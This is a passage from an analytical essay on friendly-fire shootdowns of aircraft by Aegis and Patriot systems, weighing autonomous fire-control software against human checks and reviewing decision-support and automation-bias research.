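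Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources. He reported that one operator on the Gettysburg had received a Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing. After the landing, the radar detected the jet again and an operator labeled it a missile. A second operator recognized the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the ship's software. According to Eyer, the same software also held up some Mode 5 replies and PPLI messages.

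The published findings generally support the claim that IFF and PPLI data were faulty, but the accounts of the two operators remain unconfirmed. Eyer also wrote that CEC was completely down and that the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16. If the jet was not transmitting, repairing the ship's software would not have produced a PPLI message from it.

Eyer adds that Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 query before a launch and blocks the shot if it gets a valid reply. If so, the ship already had a form of what defenders of autonomy want, an automatic block on firing at friendly aircraft, but it could not protect the two jets without a reply. By Eyer's account, the ships were also under orders to destroy anything they had not positively identified as friendly, so software that followed this order with the same data would also have fired.

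### A missing reply from faulty equipment

The crew did not know about the IFF fault, which mattered because a missing reply is stronger evidence of a missile when the equipment works well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten friendly aircraft near the ship for every missile, and that missiles never reply. If the IFF displays replies from 98 percent of friendly aircraft, only 2 percent appear silent, so silence is 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. A missing reply then raises the odds of a missile from 1:10 to 5:1, an 83 percent chance.

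If faults hide the replies of half the friendly aircraft, a missile is only twice as likely to be silent as a friendly aircraft. The odds that a silent contact is a missile are then 1:5, or about 17 percent. A calm operator who did not know about the faults would calculate the chance as 83 percent, and so would a machine programmed to treat the IFF as working.

Software could test that assumption. The Gettysburg had its own helicopter and a Hawkeye nearby, both known to be friendly. A program that regularly interrogated such aircraft could warn the crew when their replies stopped appearing, or give less weight to a missing reply from another aircraft. It would also carry the warning over from one watch to the next. Intermittent faults are harder to catch, since the helicopter's reply may appear just before the jet's fails to appear. Still, this modest improvement addresses the false belief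 that investigators described, and it doesn't require better recognition of aircraft.

### Whether better software would have had the data

The table below lists what could have identified the Super Hornets as friendly.

| Evidence | What went wrong | Would better software on the cruiser have had it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 5 reply | The IFF did not reliably display replies or match them to tracks | Yes, if the reply reached the ship and the fault was in later processing |
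| PPLI message | The Gettysburg had a PPLI fault; by Eyer's account the jet may not have been transmitting | Only if the jet sent the message |
| Continuous radar track | The crew had reduced radar coverage for the helicopter | Only with another ship's or aircraft's radar data |
| The Hawkeye's radar picture | Its radar was malfunctioning | Partly at best |
| The plan for returning aircraft | The cruiser had not joined the planning, and the air-defense plan did not reach every unit | Only if someone had sent it and entered it |
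| The carrier group's knowledge | People there did not pass it on effectively | Only over a working network |

Better software would probably have had enough information if it could draw on the whole group's data. The carrier was expecting its own jets, and its staff could see friendly symbols on at least one contact by the time of the launches. It is much less certain that the Gettysburg's own data would have been enough. That depends largely on whether the Mode 5 replies reached the ship, which the quoted findings do not establish.

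The jets' height and speed might also have helped. Many anti-ship cruise missiles fly close to the water, so a target descending slowly from high altitude toward a carrier should raise doubts that it is a missile, even without an identification reply. A classifier could have given those clues more weight than a hurried crew did. But it would have had less evidence if the radar, after returning to full coverage, had detected the jets only late and at low altitude.

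The case therefore supports only part of the third premise in the argument for autonomy. Useful data existed, and people failed to use them. But the most direct evidence had to come through equipment that had been failing for weeks, so an advanced classifier connected to it would have had the same gaps in its data. Repairing the IFF software and telling the new watch about the fault would have been more certain remedies than a better classifier.

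### The jets lost over Kuwait in 2026

On 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters taking part in the American campaign against Iran, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident. Central Command called it apparent friendly fire and said the cause was under investigation.

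Early reports disagreed even about the weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) cites anonymous sources in the Wall Street Journal who blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18, while most observers suspected a Patriot battery. Despite its title, the article gives no evidence that AI played any part. It leaves open whether the jets' transponders failed or the Kuwaiti side failed to receive or recognize their replies.

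Nine months later, *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft* (Abraham, 2026) still relied on Central Command's description and reported no finding on the cause. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports Central Command's preliminary assessment that another US aircraft incorrectly targeted an Air Force F-16 on 4 December 2026. The cause of that incident is still under investigation.

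Nobody yet knows whether better software would have had the information it needed over Kuwait. That depends on whether the F-15Es sent valid replies, whether those replies reached whoever fired, and what the Kuwaitis knew about American flights that morning. The loss of three jets in one incident does not settle the question, because an equipment fault or a single mistaken belief could have affected all three.

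Central Command reported that Iranian aircraft were attacking that morning, along with ballistic missiles and drones. In 2003, by contrast, no enemy aircraft were flying over Iraq, so a machine could have used that fact to clear the Tornado without any reply from its transponder. A machine defending Kuwait could not have ruled out an enemy aircraft that way, and would have needed positive evidence that the F-15Es were friendly.

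## Whether to remove the human or give better help

Engineers can repair equipment like the Gettysburg's IFF, but people also made fatal mistakes in these shootdowns. Removing the person is one way to prevent such mistakes, but clearer displays, advisory software, better training, safe routes for returning aircraft and shared radar tracks might work as well or better.

### What each remedy would have changed

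The table shows which link in each chain of events a remedy would have addressed.

| Remedy | Vincennes | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display of a track's recent height and speed | The false report of a descent | Little, because the jet's real flight path met the missile criteria | The failure to check the track's speed |
| Software that lists evidence for and against a label | The F-14 label | The missile label, if the software knew that no Iraqi aircraft were flying | The missile label, if the track was the jet |
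| Training | Officers' trust in reports they had not checked | The habit of firing early | The order to make the launchers ready |
| Safe return corridor | Nothing, because the airliner was already in an air corridor | The route past a Patriot battery | The route past several Patriot batteries |
| Shared and matched tracks | Little, because the ships already shared tracks | The battery's isolation | The unmatched report from the E-3 |
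| Removing the human | The crew's false reports | Nothing | The mistaken order, but not the missile label |

A corridor would have taken effect earliest, before anyone had to identify the jets. But a rule against firing at aircraft in a corridor would need an exception for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and Patriot had labeled both jets as missiles. The corridor would have protected them only if planners had kept it out of the batteries' range or programmers had made the software count a position in the corridor as evidence that an aircraft was friendly. The Tornado's published return procedure did not protect it because neither the Patriot software nor the Patriot crew took the procedure into account.

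Sharing tracks also has limits. The Vincennes and the Sides exchanged data on Flight 655, but the exchange changed the airliner's track number. Shared tracks also don't necessarily include what people have concluded from them, and the Sides's captain kept his correct opinion to himself.

Army investigators put much of the blame on training. Hawley quotes their finding that training emphasized "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment", and that Patriot was "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Better training might have stopped the director near Karbala from giving an order whose effect he did not understand. It would have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado less, because they had little information on which to base a judgment.

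### The displays developed after the Vincennes

In August 1988 Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to change the Aegis displays and give their operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Navy also started a research program, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), to find out how stress affects decisions in a ship's combat information center and what might help.

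The researchers first tested experienced officers in simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast. In *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report errors much like those the Vincennes crew made in 1988. Officers mixed up track numbers, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending and connected events with the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information. Because such mistakes were not unique to the Vincennes crew, there is reason to change the equipment as well as the people.

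The program's prototype display was for the captain and the tactical action officer, who helps the captain direct the fight. It plotted each track's height and distance over time, so nobody had to remember earlier readings. A refined version had an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing, level or descending, much like the indicator Matt Jaffe had wanted on Aegis in the 1970s.

Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, what was still unknown, and what an officer would have to assume to accept it. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that the designers wanted to show officers the reasons for an assessment instead of just an instruction. Officers had asked to see the raw data before deciding to fire. Earlier research had also found confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what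 one already believes, in trained Navy air-defense personnel, and the designers hoped to reduce it. On the Vincennes, such a panel could have shown the steady climb and the civil transponder code next to the F-14 label. It would also have shown the false Mode II reading if it took data from the supervisor's console.

Eight expert teams tested the prototype. Each ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, and the researchers varied the order. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not near the end. They were more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats, and they spent less time asking one another for basic data. The prototype made no difference to how many aircraft the teams warned or illuminated with a fire-control radar.

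These results are encouraging, but the researchers did not report how often teams shot at friendly or neutral aircraft. Defending faster helps only if the threat is real, and the Vincennes crew also thought they were defending their ship in time. Officers rated the evidence panel highly as a way to avoid such mistakes, but they spent more time on the quick summaries elsewhere on the display. The trial also couldn't show which part of the prototype helped.

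Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1998) acknowledged in *Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays* that much work remained on designing such systems and training people to use them. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith planned a later experiment to compare eight six-person teams that had the display and about five and a half hours of training with eight teams that had neither. That design would test the display and training together against ordinary practice, but not against software that fired on its own.

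### Aids that are wrong or out of date

The best controlled evidence on misidentification comes from infantry. Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, had 12 soldiers fire live ammunition at pop-up targets. Each scenario had ten enemy and five friendly targets, which differed only in camouflage pattern. An aid on the rifle identified targets correctly either every time or 60 percent of the time, and tinted goggles made the targets harder to see.

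The aid's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, but not how many enemies they missed. An unreliable aid therefore seems to endanger friends more than it lets enemies escape. Using the aid did not noticeably slow the soldiers down, so a check need not take long if the answer is already in view.

*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) reports two experiments with simulated infantry combat, each with 24 people. The first compared a rifle-mounted IFF device, a handheld map of friendly positions and no aid. Both aids led to significantly fewer shots at friends and more at enemies. In the second, the researchers delayed the map's updates by ten seconds. People then shot significantly more friends, even when they knew about the delay.

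People leaned toward shooting when they had the map, and leaned strongly that way when the map was delayed. They may have assumed that anyone not on the map was an enemy, much as Patriot's software counted a missing reply toward a hostile classification. An airliner at 380 knots flies about one nautical mile in ten seconds, so a similar delay could separate a friendly aircraft from its marker on a radar screen.

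On the Gettysburg, old IFF replies stayed on the display and the new watch did not know about the fault. The two studies suggest that telling the watch might not have been enough. It would have been safer for the software to remove old replies or mark them clearly. But neither study tested radar operators, and soldiers with rifles are only a rough guide to how a cruiser's crew would behave.

### Advice from an AI on aircraft

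*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested AI advice on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant judged ten airplanes, with seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually got a recommendation, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

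People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people most prone to automation bias. But a changed answer may be right or wrong, so these rates measure how readily people took advice more than how often it misled them. In the practice rounds, participants were right only 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

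Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture showed enough to reveal the mistake, the cadets followed the advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the comparison group 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates adjust for differences such as age and practice scores.

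The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain these results, but the cadets took the survey three years after the public did, and the study did not test the training itself.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong. Since the advice was right about half the time, the researchers must have counted roughly nine in ten trials with correct advice as rejections. The cadets had identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice, so they are unlikely to have started with so many wrong answers. The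 count probably includes people who already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answers.

The low rate of following bad advice doesn't directly apply to Patriot. Participants judged each picture before getting advice, whereas Patriot crews saw a track the computer had already labeled. Kahn and colleagues also left the harder rounds out of this comparison because a hidden feature made the advice impossible to check. Those rounds were closer to what the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced.

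The two studies also can't show whether a good machine would do better alone. The researchers made the AI right or wrong at random, so it would have scored about 50 percent on its own.

### When a human check helps

A person who checks a machine can stop its mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. Let e be the share of the machine's alarms that are mistaken, c the share of mistaken alarms that the person stops, and r the share of correct alarms that the person wrongly stops. If both kinds of error count equally, the check helps when:

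e × c > (1 − e) × r

Suppose 1 percent of the alarms are mistaken and the person stops 90 percent of those. The check helps only if the person wrongly stops fewer than about 1 in 110 correct alarms. Few people are likely to be that accurate, which is a strong argument for removing the human from a very accurate system.

Patriot was much less accurate than that in 2003. Its fratricide rate puts e at about 18 percent, and e is probably higher for the software's alarms alone. A crew that caught half the mistakes could have wrongly blocked shots at up to 11 percent of the real missiles without increasing the total number of errors. If letting a missile through is ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet, that limit falls to about 1 percent. Even with Patriot's 2003 error rate, a crew that vetoed shots carelessly could have done more harm than good.

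A person can catch many of the machine's mistakes without overriding many correct alarms only if they have information the machine has not used, have enough time to use it, and tend to err in different cases from the machine.

| Person | Different information | Time | Errors separate from the machine's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado's Patriot crew | Almost none | A minute at most | No, because the missing reply misled both |
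| F/A-18's tactical director | Some, but unused | Seconds | Doubtful, because he relied on batteries running the same software |
| Captain of the Vincennes | Yes, but some of it was false | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Yes, because the computer had the height and code right |

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado interrogated the track, but that only repeated a test whose result the software had already taken into account. If the screen had shown separate evidence, such as the location of the friendly base, the crew might have recognized the mistake in as little as ten seconds, which would hardly have been enough time to reach the battalion by radio through another battery.

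The tactical director near Karbala had better information for a check, the E-3's report and the track's speed, but only seconds to use it. He also seems not to have known that his order would fire the missiles. If he didn't know he was making the final decision, he couldn't serve as a check on it.

Alpha Battery, farther south, used the same kind of software and saw a similar false label on the second jet, but its officers had more time. According to Riggs's unnamed sources, they examined the flight data and held fire. If that account is right, it is the best evidence from the war that a person with time and the right data could catch Patriot's mistakes.

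On the Vincennes, by contrast, Captain Rogers was relying on reports from his crew, and the main computer had better data than they did. Kahn and colleagues describe this as people rejecting a machine's correct answer, and write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The official record doesn't support that claim, because Aegis could not identify aircraft types.

Rogers lacked software to check his crew's reports against the main computer's data. Such software would have met all the conditions for a useful check. The computer had its own altitude and transponder readings, the comparison would have taken an instant, and the crew's expectation of an attack would not have biased it. Rogers had known of the possible threat for 3 minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. That was long enough to read a warning, though he might still have fired.

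### Attacks that leave no time

Defenders of autonomy can reply that some attacks are too fast for any human check. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander, opens with a fictional example. An Aegis destroyer is sailing near a Chinese outpost in the South China Sea, with its weapons set to require an operator's permission to fire. By the time the alarm sounds, anti-ship missiles flying at three times the speed of sound are less than five seconds away, and the ship launches its defenses too late.

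At that speed a missile covers nearly three nautical miles in five seconds. Nobody could look up a flight plan or call another ship in that time, so a rule that requires approval for every shot could be fatal. Montgomery argues that policymakers who insist on human judgment are relying on outdated assumptions about how much time there is. She wants militaries to build trust in autonomous weapons by making the weapons' decisions predictable and traceable. But she warns that an accidental launch in such a place could look like an American attack on China.

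Critics can answer that most of the 2003 air war was unlike this, since friendly flights vastly outnumbered missiles. Patriot had also been tracking the F/A-18s as unknown aircraft before the alarm. The time available to check a returning jet starts when the radar first detects it, or even earlier, when planners choose its route. A crew that has already matched a track to a friendly flight has much less to work out if the label changes to "missile". Crews can't do this work in advance for a missile that appears only seconds before impact.

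In a paper for CNA, Lewis suggests that militaries introduce lethal autonomy first in missions where it is easiest to tell targets from everyone else. A ship facing supersonic missiles far from any air route would be a better candidate than a Patriot battery beneath the path of returning jets. In either place, software that fires on its own could still check matched tracks and the positions of friendly corridors, because this takes a computer almost no time, but people would have to supply that information before the attack.
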